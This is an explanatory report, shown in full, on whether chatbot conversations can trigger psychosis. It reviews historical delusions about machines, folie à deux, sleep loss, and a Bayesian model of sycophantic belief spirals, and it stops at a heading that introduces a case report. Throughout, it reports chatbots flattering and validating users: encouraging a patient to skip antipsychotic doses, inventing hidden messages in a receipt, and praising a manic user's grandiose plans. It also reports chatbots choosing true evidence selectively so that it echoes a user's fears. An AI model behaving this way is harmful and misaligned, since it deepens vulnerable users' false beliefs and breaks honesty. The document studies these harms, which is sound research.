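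If lost sleep causes most of the harm, limiting night-time use might prevent more cases than making chatbots less agreeable. To separate the effect of the conversations from those of lost sleep and isolation, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with people who sleep as little and see as few friends but spend their time on other things. If the chatbot users still became psychotic more often, the conversations would be the likely reason.

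### Tests for a new trigger

The history of these other triggers suggests six tests for whether chatbots can precipitate psychosis. No trigger clearly passes all six, and cannabis does poorly on specificity, but a proposed trigger that failed most of them would be implausible.

- Timing: heavy use should begin before the first symptoms, including the mild ones of the prodrome. The date of diagnosis is too late a marker.
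- Dose: people who use chatbots more, or more intensely, should have a higher risk, and the gradient should survive adjustment for drugs, unemployment and earlier illness.
- Specificity: the risk should be greater than for other activities that cost as much sleep and company. It would also help if psychosis rose more than depression and anxiety did.
- Recovery on removal: people should improve when they stop, preferably before they start medication. Stopping can itself be a shock, though. Chesney, Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosis associated with cannabis withdrawal*, found 44 published cases in which psychosis began after a person gave up cannabis, so a user who gets worse on losing a chatbot does not prove it harmless.
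- Recurrence on return: symptoms should come back when the person resumes heavy use after a long healthy interval. Doctors can't ethically arrange this, but patients sometimes do it themselves.
- A rise in incidence: where heavy use spreads quickly, first episodes should become more common than in the years before. North Wales had an exposure that came and went within a year and a single asylum that counted everyone. Chatbots reached most countries at about the same time and have stayed, which leaves few places for comparison.

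## Delusions about earlier technologies

People have had delusions about machines for at least two hundred years. Patients have believed that magnets, radio waves, hidden cameras or internet routers were watching or controlling them. Psychiatrists usually infer that the technology supplies the content of the delusion while the illness has other causes. If this is also true of chatbots, AI-associated psychosis may be a long-known illness in which the delusions now involve chatbots. The older cases give that view some support, but less than people often assume.

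### James Tilly Matthews and the air loom

The best-documented early case is James Tilly Matthews, a Welsh tea-broker who entered London's Bethlem Hospital in January 1797. John Haslam, the hospital's apothecary, described Matthews's beliefs in *Illustrations of Madness* (1810). Matthews thought that a gang of four men and three women was tormenting him from a room near London Wall with a machine called an air loom. He believed it ran on gases and vapours, including the "effluvia of dogs", and held him from hundreds of feet away with a warp of fine magnetic threads. He thought the gang could use it to stop his circulation, which they called "lobster-cracking", or to keep an unwanted idea floating in his mind for hours like a kite. He also believed that they spoke to him silently, in "brain-sayings", and that similar gangs controlled government ministers.

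The machine combined two exciting sciences of the day, the chemistry of gases and mesmerism, a method of healing that relied on a supposed magnetic fluid passing between people. But Matthews seems to have been ill before he believed in it. He had gone to Paris to try to make peace between Britain and revolutionary France, but the French arrested him in 1793 and held him for about three years. The historian Mike Jay recounts in *James Tilly Matthews and the Air Loom* that Matthews came home in 1796 and wrote letters accusing the government of increasingly far-fetched conspiracies. That December he interrupted a debate in the House of Commons to accuse Lord Liverpool of treason. Fuchs notes in *Being a Psycho-Machine* that a letter Matthews sent Liverpool the same month already seems paranoid and complains of secret "machinations", but does not mention a machine. Matthews himself said he began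 hearing the gang's voices around Michaelmas 1798, about twenty months after he entered Bethlem.

In a French prison in 1795, another inmate asked Matthews whether he knew the art of "talking with your brains" by means of a magnet. Jay suspects that this encounter, and perhaps a session of mesmerism, gave Matthews the idea. But imprisonment during the Terror is more likely than talk about magnets to have precipitated his illness, if anything in those years did. Some of the technical detail came after the delusion had formed. Matthews had long described a cluster of upright tubes on the machine before he found "an exact likeness" in an encyclopaedia and learned that it was an electric battery.

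His case also shows that an examination can miss a delusion. In 1809 two physicians who had each interviewed him several times swore in court that he was sane, while eight others swore that he was deranged.

### Tausk's influencing machine

A century later the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk proposed that this order of events was typical. *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (1919) describes patients who felt that enemies were working on them with an apparatus of levers, wires and batteries, which they could explain only vaguely. Tausk thought that such patients first notice strange changes in their body, thoughts or feelings that they can't explain, later blame another person's influence, such as telepathy, and may eventually blame a machine. Many patients with the same complaints never mentioned a machine.

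Tausk's main example was Natalija A., a 31-year-old former philosophy student who was deaf and answered him in writing. She said that an electrical machine made in Berlin had influenced her for six and a half years. She described it as having the form of her body, with a trunk like a coffin lid, and said that when someone struck it, she felt the blow in the same place. She believed the operator was a professor whose courtship she had refused, and that he had turned to the machine after failing to sway her by suggestion.

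This fits Tausk's sequence, but the evidence is a deluded patient's memory of events years earlier. Tausk acknowledged that he had never seen the whole sequence in one person. He also interpreted the machine as a symbol of the patient's genitals. Few psychiatrists today would accept that theory, but his observation about the order of symptoms doesn't depend on it.

Fuchs adds that before the Industrial Revolution, patients who felt controlled by something outside them blamed magic, demons or the devil. If these were the same experiences, they did not require machines. But he thinks machines suit such experiences unusually well, because a machine can act from a distance by means most people can't see or understand.

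### Internet, film and social media delusions

Doctors began to report delusions about the internet within a few years of the public gaining access to it. Burns, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *‘The algorithm is hacked’*, mention a 1997 report of a man who believed that a neighbour was publishing his personal information online and that the internet controlled his life. In 2005 Vaughan Bell and colleagues described four British patients who either used the internet to explain odd experiences, such as hearing voices, or believed that persecutors were reaching them through it.

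Bell's group saw an advantage in delusions about the internet, because patients can test them. Mind Hacks' *Internet features in modern paranoid delusions* (2005), a blog post by a member of the group, points out that a patient can check what a computer is able to do, whereas nobody can set limits to a spirit's powers. One of the four patients tested a belief by using the internet with a clinician, and the results counted against it. A chatbot may be much worse for such tests, since it may well say yes to a patient who asks whether the belief is true.

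In 2012 Joel and Ian Gold described five patients who believed that their lives were being filmed for an audience and compared themselves to the hero of the 1998 film *The Truman Show*. The patients used the film to describe their belief, but the belief combines common delusional themes: being watched, being important, and finding personal messages in ordinary events. One patient studied by Burns and colleagues thought that his "real" parents had replaced the lamps in his home with "camera lamps". Others found messages in Spotify playlists or in an acquaintance's changing Facebook profile photos. One woman thought that Instagram was responding to her thoughts as she had them.

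### How common technology-themed delusions are

The count covering the longest period comes from the psychiatric hospital in Ljubljana. In *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*, Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008) examined 120 records, ten from each decade. The records were chosen at random, according to Mind Hacks' *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me* (2008). Delusions of outside influence and control that had technical themes increased significantly after radio and television spread through Slovenia. Ten patients per decade is a very small sample, but a study of an American hospital's records from 1913 to 1999 found a similar rise, with delusions about radio, television, the telephone and radar.

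*Nature of Persecutors and Their Behaviors in the Delusions of Schizophrenia*, a Korean study of 124 patients, found no overall difference between the late 1990s and the late 2000s in who the persecutors were or what they did. The researchers thought ten years might be too short for a change to appear.

The main modern figures come from Burns and colleagues, who read the records of all 228 adults who attended a day programme for psychotic disorders at the University of California, Los Angeles, between December 2016 and May 2024. Nearly all (94.3%) had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Of the 201 with delusions, 104 (51.7%) mentioned new technology. The most common belief, which 40 patients held, was that someone had hacked their phone, computer or wifi. About a quarter of the 104 mentioned social media, 21 patients mentioned hidden cameras, microphones or other devices, and 11 had some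 version of the Truman Show delusion.

The odds that a patient's delusions involved technology rose by about 15% with each later year of admission. At that rate the odds would roughly triple from 2016 to 2024, but the confidence interval runs from almost no rise to more than an eightfold one. Clinicians may also have asked about technology more often as they became aware of the subject. The paper is also inconsistent about how many patients had technology-themed delusions. Its table of patient characteristics lists 77, not 104, and if 77 is right the share falls to about 38%.

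*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 sources, from Haslam's book to recent work on AI. Only 14 were empirical studies, and the rest were case reports, earlier reviews, and historical or conceptual writing. The review concludes that a few old themes, such as surveillance, control and persecution, recur in delusions, and that people describe them in terms of the technology of their day. Psychiatrists call this pathoplasticity, meaning that culture shapes how an illness appears.

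### Does technology supply only the content?

These counts show that delusions have changed, but they can't show whether technology made anyone ill, because everyone in them was already a patient. Suppose a town has 100 new cases of psychosis a year, and after chatbots arrive, 20% of new patients have delusions about them. If there are still 100 new cases, 20 people who would have become deluded about something else are now deluded about chatbots. If there are 125, chatbots may have added 25. The share is 20% in both cases, so telling them apart requires the total number of new cases, which neither the Slovenian nor the Californian study measured.

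Better evidence for the usual view comes from people who had never used the technology they had delusions about. Bokhari and colleagues cite several reports of patients who had delusions about the internet but had never used it, or even a computer, and doctors at Vanderbilt have since seen AI-themed delusions in patients who had not used a chatbot. In those patients the technology can only have been a theme. But we can learn little from these cases about someone who became ill after months of heavy use. It would also be a mistake to rule out a chatbot's influence because it doesn't feature in the delusions, since a chatbot that kept someone awake for a week might help to bring on a psychosis that was entirely about the neighbours.

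Bokhari and colleagues concede that pathoplasticity is hard to refute, because any new technology that turns up in a delusion seems to confirm it. They suggest that researchers predict in advance which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies. That would be a fairer test of how culture affects the content of delusions, but it wouldn't show whether any extra cases of psychosis occurred.

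A few psychiatrists have argued that the age of machines brought more cases of psychosis. *Rethinking Schizophrenia in the Context of the Person and Their Circumstances* summarises the work of Edward Hare, Fuller Torrey and Judy Miller, who pointed to rising schizophrenia after industrialisation and scant evidence of it before. On this view, the first unmistakable description of the illness is Haslam's account of Matthews. But the nineteenth century also brought crowded cities, large asylums and better records, so a rise in recorded cases would not implicate machines in particular. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Fuchs's view that earlier patients had the same experiences and blamed demons.

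### Earlier claims that technology played a causal role

Some doctors suspected that the internet contributed to psychosis as well as supplying a theme for delusions. In 2011 Uri Nitzan and colleagues in Israel described what they called internet-related psychosis in three people with no psychiatric history. The three were lonely or had recently lost someone, and they had little experience with computers. In *Ever-present threats from information technology*, Mason and colleagues (2014) write that the cases involved intense "hyper-personal" relationships with strangers on social media and a blurred sense of where the self ended.

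These three cases are the closest that the literature on earlier technologies comes to the chatbot cases, because the people involved received replies to what they typed. But the replies came from other humans, and three cases with no comparison group can't show how often such relationships end in psychosis. Loneliness and loss could have led to both the relationship and the illness.

Nitzan and colleagues thought their patients were more vulnerable because they had difficulty understanding how social networks worked. Mason and colleagues found that the patients in almost all the internet cases published by then were relatively unfamiliar with technology. Many people in the chatbot cases, by contrast, had used a chatbot for hours a day. But using a chatbot that much teaches a person little about how it produces its answers, so a similar confusion could be involved.

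Other writers have made the more limited claim that technology affects the course of an illness. *Sociopolitical events and technical innovations* (2000) suggests that innovations may affect both the course of an illness and the content of delusions. In UCLA Health's *Social media reinforces delusions. It’s making schizophrenia harder to treat*, a clinician describes patients whose immersion in online conspiracy theories led them to do things they would not otherwise have done. In Flathers and colleagues' terms, social media would then be an amplifier. That is plausible, but it rests on clinical impressions of people who already had schizophrenia.

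### A machine that answers

The main reply to the argument from history is that a chatbot can tell a user what an event means, and that this is its most important difference from every earlier machine. A patient of Burns and colleagues became suspicious when his router reset itself twice, but he had to work out for himself what that meant. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, cite reports of chatbots telling users that the FBI was targeting them. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* similarly argues that generative AI offers continuous dialogue that can mirror a user's feelings and supply stories that confirm their beliefs.

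Most delusions also involve other minds. Pappa et al. (2025) studied 205 descriptions of delusions in London health records and found that 83.4% explicitly involved an imagined social agent, such as a persecutor. Matthews had to imagine the seven members of his gang and everything they said. One of them, Sir Archy, would tell him he was mistaken when he insisted that something was true. A chatbot, by contrast, produces replies that anyone can read on the screen, and it tends to agree with the user.

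Chatbots converse with their users, which makes the history of earlier technologies a weaker guide to their effects. We can infer little about chatbots from the fact that a radio doesn't precipitate psychosis. Bokhari and colleagues, who otherwise favour the content view, allow that a chatbot may sometimes help to shape the delusion itself. This only makes a causal role more plausible, and Tong and colleagues say it remains an open question whether chatbots cause psychosis, reinforce it or merely give it a theme.

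### Folie à deux

The closest precedent for chatbot-related delusions may be folie à deux ("madness of two"), in which someone with a psychotic illness passes a delusion on to a companion, typically the more dependent of the two. Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described it in 1877. Most published cases involve couples, siblings, or parents and children who live together and see few other people. Some theorists now use the idea as a model for interactions between users and chatbots.

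Many of the companions in folie à deux were not healthy beforehand, so the condition doesn't clearly show that close, isolated conversation can produce a delusion in a healthy person. Depression, dementia and intellectual disability are common among the companions in published cases, and blood relatives may share an inherited risk. We have no reliable figure for how many had been well, because the evidence consists of cases that doctors found interesting enough to publish. Cases involving a previously healthy spouse are stronger evidence than those involving a sibling, since spouses don't usually share genes for psychosis.

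Doctors have traditionally treated the companion by separating the pair. According to ICD-10, an earlier edition of the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the companion's delusions usually disappear after separation. This claim is partly circular, because a companion who stays deluded is likely to receive a different diagnosis. Some companions recover after separation alone. Others also need medication, and when doctors start both together they can't tell which one helped.

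How the model applies to chatbots depends on where the delusion began. If a user already has a delusion and the chatbot agrees with it, the user resembles the person who was ill first, and the chatbot is at most an amplifier. The comparison supports calling the chatbot a catalyst only if a healthy user adopted a false belief that came largely from the chatbot.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old patient who was already ill when he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. He had previously had counselling for social anxiety, and believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Doctors had diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. The chatbot repeatedly agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

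The clinicians borrowed from the treatment of shared delusions. They talked with Noah about the relationship and the harm the advice had done, rather than arguing about whether he was right. He agreed to delete his chat history, limit his chatbot use to short supervised tasks and join an in-person support group. They also switched him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill. Over about three months he came to hold his delusions less firmly and began to complain that the chatbot had misled him. His improvement closely followed his acceptance of the injections, so the medication may account for much of it.

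## How conversation could produce a delusion: theories and mathematical models

Psychiatrists and computer scientists have proposed several ways that talking to a chatbot could help produce a delusion, or fixed false belief, in a healthy person. A single case could involve all of them, but each would leave different evidence in chat logs or sleep records, so such records could rule some of them out.

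### From everyday use to fixation

*Delusions by design* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025), from Hamilton Morrin's group at King's College London, traces one such path. According to *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025), the group read news articles describing 17 cases and noticed a similar progression in some of them. A person starts by using a chatbot for everyday tasks. It does these well, so they come to trust it and move on to personal, emotional or philosophical questions, where wrong answers are much harder to spot. The chatbot tends to validate what the person says and keep the conversation going. The themes that excite the person grow, the person talks to the chatbot more, and eventually their beliefs drift so far from other people's that it is hard to get back.

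The people in these cases developed three main kinds of belief. Some thought they were having a spiritual awakening, had a mission or had uncovered a hidden truth. Others thought the AI was conscious or a god, and a third group believed it loved them.

Morrin's group thinks the gradual pace matters because a safety system may react to a sudden delusional statement but miss the same statement when the conversation reaches it in small steps. Chatbots also usually find a sensible interpretation of a rambling, illogical message and reply to that, whereas a friend might ask what the message meant.

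This path describes how some people developed a delusion, but it doesn't show how risky the early steps are, because the group started from people who had become deluded. Many users must move from asking about spreadsheets to discussing the meaning of life without coming to harm. The theory requires a period in which the user already trusted the chatbot and had no strange beliefs. If most full chat logs contained the delusion from the first personal message, gradual drift would be the wrong explanation, and reverse causation would look more likely. *Delusions by design* says in its abstract that it is unclear whether chatbots can produce psychosis in people with no existing vulnerability.

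### Why chatbots agree with their users

Companies usually train a chatbot in two stages. It first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of writing, and is then trained on people's ratings of its answers. Sycophancy arises in the second stage. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out that raters favour comforting conclusions and ones they already agree with, so the chatbot learns to validate people whether or not that is good for them in the long run. Training for other pleasant qualities can have similar effects. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories and endorse users' mistakes.

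The best-known sycophancy failure was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. It flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A change in training can thus easily make a chatbot more sycophantic for a very large number of people at once. The update alone doesn't explain the cases of AI-associated psychosis, since it lasted only days and many of the reported conversations went on for weeks.

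### The two-way loop

Dohnány and colleagues argue that the danger comes from a loop they call bidirectional belief amplification. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user becomes more confident and says so. Because a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, the user's stronger statement pushes the next reply further in the same direction. Without this loop, sycophancy would only make a chatbot a poor adviser. The paper's title refers to folie à deux, a delusion shared by two people.

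They tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Every conversation began with the user saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was deliberate. The researchers instructed the simulated users to be paranoid to different degrees and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from encouraging paranoia to asking open questions. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the chatbot predicted more paranoid messages from the user on the next turn, and vice versa, with effects of similar size (coefficients of 0.37 and 0.45).

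This result is informative about the chatbot because the experiment used a real one, although its instructions made it paranoid in some conversations. It is much weaker evidence about the user, a worried employee played by a language model. Like the chatbot, that model adapts to whatever text it receives, so its growing paranoia is not evidence that a person's would grow. Dohnány and colleagues accept this limit and call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

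Long conversations do not inevitably produce this loop. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found that a long history of delusional conversation made some models worse, while safer models often used their established relationship with the user to intervene. Some took responsibility for their earlier mistakes so that the user would not feel betrayed when they changed course. If the same history can make one model more delusional and another more helpful, the loop depends on how companies build chatbots.

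A chatbot may contribute more to a delusion than agreement. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) distinguishes agreement from copying the user's style of language and from inventing new material that fits the user's own history and ideas. Agreement alone would not have produced the details ChatGPT gave one man who asked it to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It called for a "full forensic-textual glyph analysis" and claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

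Augustin and colleagues consider folie à deux only a metaphor, because a chatbot has no delusion of its own to pass on. They think users who were healthy beforehand are better compared to people who come to believe conspiracy theories or join cults. Their "amplification spiral" models a process, and they say it doesn't explain why only a minority of users are affected.

In a feedback loop, the user and the chatbot must each influence the other. If real users became more convinced at the same rate whether the chatbot agreed or pushed back, its replies would not be driving the change. Researchers have since fitted a model of mutual influence to real conversations with people who became deluded. This is a better test than having two copies of the same program talk to each other.

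### Ordinary events that feel loaded with meaning

Another theory starts with the old observation that, before a delusion forms, many patients go through a period in which ordinary things seem strangely important. A stranger's cough or the number on a bus seems to mean something, though the person can't yet say what. Psychiatrists call this aberrant salience. In an influential 2003 account, the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur linked it to dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps mark events as worth attention. He proposed that when the brain releases dopamine at the wrong moments, irrelevant events seem to matter, and the delusion is the person's attempt to explain why.

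Someone in this state badly wants an explanation. A friend might say the bus number was a coincidence, but a sycophantic chatbot may treat it as a clue and offer a theory that connects it to yesterday's cough. The chatbot would then help turn a vague sense of meaning into a definite belief.

In that version the illness is already under way and the chatbot at most amplifies it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest a stronger version in which the chatbot is a catalyst, because repeated validation itself leads the user to fixate on a theme and then to find personal meaning in random information. The two versions differ on whether the validation or the sense of personal meaning comes first, so a diary, a friend's recollection or messages to other people could help to decide between them. If a man was already reading meaning into number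 plates a month before he began his long conversations, the stronger version fails in his case. If a user's false beliefs never go beyond what the chatbot told them, and they have no sense that the rest of the world has changed, aberrant salience probably played no part.

In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) suggest why a chatbot's confirmation might be so persuasive. They treat its replies as testimony, which people weigh against what they already believe. A warm tone, a memory of earlier conversations and long, fluent answers may increase the weight people give it. In one study they cite, longer answers made users more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. They suggest that higher dopamine levels may increase the weight further, and note that early cases include people taking stimulants or dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's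 disease. These drugs can contribute to psychosis without a chatbot, so the cases are weak evidence. The suggestion would be more convincing if people on such drugs changed their minds more than others did after the same conversation.

### Catching an elated mood

Østergaard thinks mania may need a separate explanation, because it is mainly a disorder of mood and energy. In a 2025 editorial on emotion contagion, he proposes that a chatbot can worsen an elated mood by mirroring it, much as people catch moods from each other. The chatbot may praise someone whose self-esteem is already too high, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage heightened sexual interest, and stay available all night.

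To test this, he opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least hypomanic (hypomania is a milder form of mania). ChatGPT congratulated him on his successes, followed him from one subject to the next and asked him for more ideas. It drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress he claimed to have met during a family dinner. It also named and pitched a cryptocurrency company whose token would respond to the positions of the planets. When he stopped pretending and asked whether it could identify the problem, ChatGPT described the risk accurately. This made him wonder whether a chatbot could run such a check in the background and adjust its tone.

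Østergaard acknowledges that this was one conversation and he may have steered the chatbot's replies. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports very similar replies from ChatGPT to a real patient. When the man asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, ChatGPT told him he had "a billion-pound brain". But drugs had brought on his mania, so the replies are evidence that chatbots mirror elation, not that they start it.

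There is some evidence of mood contagion in healthy people. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced how users rated their own mood. But a slight improvement in mood after a chat is much milder than a week of mania. If contagion contributes to mania, the chatbot's excitement should come before at least part of the user's. If logs showed users already writing fast, elated messages at all hours while the chatbot was still replying calmly, the chatbot would be following their mood rather than driving it. Calmer replies should also help. If users in a rising mood did just as badly with a subdued chatbot, contagion could not be contributing much.

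### Lost sleep and withdrawal

Chatbots could also do harm through lost sleep and isolation, almost regardless of what they say. Hudon and Stip add that emotionally charged conversations may keep the body in a state of arousal, which makes it harder to sleep afterwards. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that adolescents may be especially at risk because their brains are still developing. The last step in this theory, from sleep loss to psychosis, is better supported than the last step in any of the others, since experiments have shown that severe sleep deprivation can produce psychotic symptoms in healthy people. There is weaker support for the claim that chatbots make people lose that much sleep.

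Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal even if the chatbot never writes anything obviously unsafe. Two users can also write similar messages even if one is calm and the other agitated. If so, a search for delusional or dangerous replies would miss some of the harm, and researchers would need data on users' sleep as well as their messages.

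The indirect route is unusually easy to refute in a given case. If a user's watch recorded eight hours of sleep a night and they kept seeing friends and family while the delusion grew, neither lost sleep nor isolation can have caused it. Across many users, the theory predicts that a blunt, argumentative chatbot would be just as harmful as a flattering one if both kept people up equally late.

### A mathematical model of the spiral

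In the theories so far, the delusion depends on some weakness in the user, such as a bias, an illness or exhaustion. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a user with none of these could still be misled. Their paper, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, models a conversation with an ideal Bayesian, someone who starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it to new evidence exactly as probability theory requires.

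In their example, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. If they were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
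3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. If it replies impartially, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. If it replies sycophantically, it makes whichever claim will most strengthen the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, true or not.
4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

The degree of sycophancy, π, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. It ranges from 0, for a chatbot that is always impartial, to 1, for one that is always sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put real chatbots between 50% and 70%.

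The update in the last step follows Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write in terms of odds:

new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of this reply if vaccines are dangerous ÷ chance of this reply if they are safe)

The user in the basic model doesn't know about sycophancy and assumes every reply is honest and randomly chosen. A reply that points to danger therefore multiplies the odds she gives to danger by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and a reply that points to safety divides them by 1.5. Here is how six rounds might go with a chatbot that always flatters.

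| Round | Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Opinion she states | What the reply supports | New odds | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Dangerous | Danger | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | Dangerous | Danger | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | Safe | Safety | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | Dangerous | Danger | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 69% | Dangerous | Danger | 3.38 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 77% | Dangerous | Danger | 5.06 to 1 | 84% |

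Her arithmetic is correct, and her only error is to treat the replies as independent evidence when they echo what she said. As her belief grows, she voices it more often and receives more support for it. In the third round she happens to express the opposite view, and the chatbot supports that just as readily, because it isn't trying to persuade her of anything.

Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as the user growing more confident in the false claim over time. They call it catastrophic if she becomes at least 99% sure within 100 rounds, which happens once replies pointing to danger outnumber those pointing to safety by 12. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

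With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare, though an unlucky run of true but misleading evidence occasionally caused one. The rate rose with sycophancy and was significantly above that baseline even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When the chatbot always flattered, half of the users became almost certain of the falsehood and the rest became almost certain of the truth, for equally bad reasons. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused some spirals, but significantly fewer at every level, so much of the harm came from fitting the claims to what the user had said.

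The settings imply a tipping point. Suppose half of the replies are sycophantic. The impartial half point to danger 40% of the time whatever she thinks, while the sycophantic half do so as often as she says that vaccines are dangerous. While she is less than 60% sure of the danger, most replies point to safety and tend to make her less sure. Above 60%, most point to danger and tend to make her more sure. An early run of replies that happen to point to danger can therefore determine what she ends up believing, which is why users who start out identical finish so far apart.

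The 50% starting point favors the theory. It may be realistic for a nervous parent reading about vaccines, but few healthy people are evenly split on whether they live in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues say that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of catastrophic spirals without changing the overall pattern. But a user who started with 1% belief in the false claim would voice it only about once in a hundred rounds, so even a chatbot that always flattered her would nearly always confirm the truth. For the model to explain bizarre beliefs, users would have to reach them through a series of claims that each seem fairly plausible by the time they come up. A man might first accept that his formula is interesting, then that it is new, and only later that it could break the world's encryption. Morrin's group described a similar gradual path, but the model contains only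 one claim, so it doesn't test this.

### Why honesty and warnings are not enough

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that never states a falsehood but still chooses which truths to mention. This reduced catastrophic spirals without eliminating them. Given two pieces of true evidence, the chatbot can find at least one that points to danger 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot that picked one at random would report danger 40% of the time. The remedy helps because the chatbot can't confirm a worried user's fear when both pieces point to safety. But she still thinks it chose at random, so she gives selected evidence the same weight as typical evidence. A chatbot that cites a real source for every statement could still mislead her by choosing which sources to cite.

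The second remedy was to warn the user. A warned user knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often, so she has to estimate both its sycophancy and the safety of vaccines. If it flatters her nearly all the time, she soon notices that its replies follow her opinions and stops trusting it, and her belief stays near 50%. Moderate sycophancy is harder to deal with because many of the replies are honest and worth listening to, and when the chatbot agrees with her, she can't tell whether it is flattering her or she is right. Catastrophic spirals were much rarer among warned users than unwarned ones, but they were still significantly above the baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, they became less common because the flattery was easier to detect.

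Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the strategy. They also point out that two men in well-known cases, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions kept growing.

When the remedies were combined, a small effect remained, and it was significant when at least a fifth of replies were sycophantic. The truthful chatbot misled a warned user more than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery. Still, both remedies made catastrophic spirals much less common, and in some conditions the remaining increase was small. Chandra and colleagues argue that a small increase still matters when a billion people use chatbots.

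### From false belief to psychosis

The model shows that sycophancy can make a perfectly rational person confident of something false, but this is far from psychosis. The model's user isn't frightened or elated, hears no voices and has no disordered thinking, and her belief isn't fixed. If she became 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous and then switched to an impartial source, her confidence would on average return to 50% after about 60 replies. A delusion would not yield to evidence in this way, so the model's "delusional spirals" don't end in delusions. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only how beliefs form, and that people in the reported cases often have other problems, such as withdrawing from friends.

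The false belief may be only the first step. A man who is convinced that he has made a historic discovery has a reason to stay up all night, stop answering his friends and talk to the chatbot even more. The lost sleep and isolation might then lead to psychosis. This is plausible, but many people are completely sure of a conspiracy theory and never become psychotic, so something besides confidence must make a person unable to give up the belief.

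*Playing with the dials of belief* mentions one candidate, a computer model that predates today's chatbots, in which simulated people decide how much to trust an adviser. When the adviser was reliable only some of the time, they were more likely to form false beliefs that they held with certainty and resisted correcting. Chandra's user lacks that resistance. Chatbots are unreliable in much the same way, since they are often right but sometimes invent things, but nobody has shown that this leads chatbot users to form such beliefs. Severe sleep loss and aberrant salience are other candidates, and both have more support from research on psychosis in general.

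To connect a spiral with psychosis, researchers would need dated records of the same people's conversations, sleep and symptoms, starting before the belief took hold. If the spiral led to psychosis, the conviction should appear first in the records, then lost sleep or the sense that unrelated events carry messages, and only then a belief that survives clear disproof. Records of what happens after the person stops using the chatbot would also help. Morrin and colleagues note that a short break weakens some users' convictions, while others remain deluded. They think this persistence may point to an underlying vulnerability that the episode has activated. A user whose belief fades after a few days away from the chatbot resembles the person in Chandra's model and may never have been psychotic.

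## Case reports

The case report that bears most directly on the question describes a Danish man in his twenties who became manic and deluded in 2025 after weeks of intense conversation with ChatGPT. He had never been psychotic, had no earlier diagnosis and had no relatives with a serious mental illness, so he meets every standard for "no psychiatric history" that can be checked. He also left nearly all the records needed for a causal argument: a diary from before his illness, a complete chat log and sleep data from a smartwatch. His psychiatrist and Østergaard, who had raised the original hypothesis in 2023, published the case as a preprint in August 2026.

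### The Danish student

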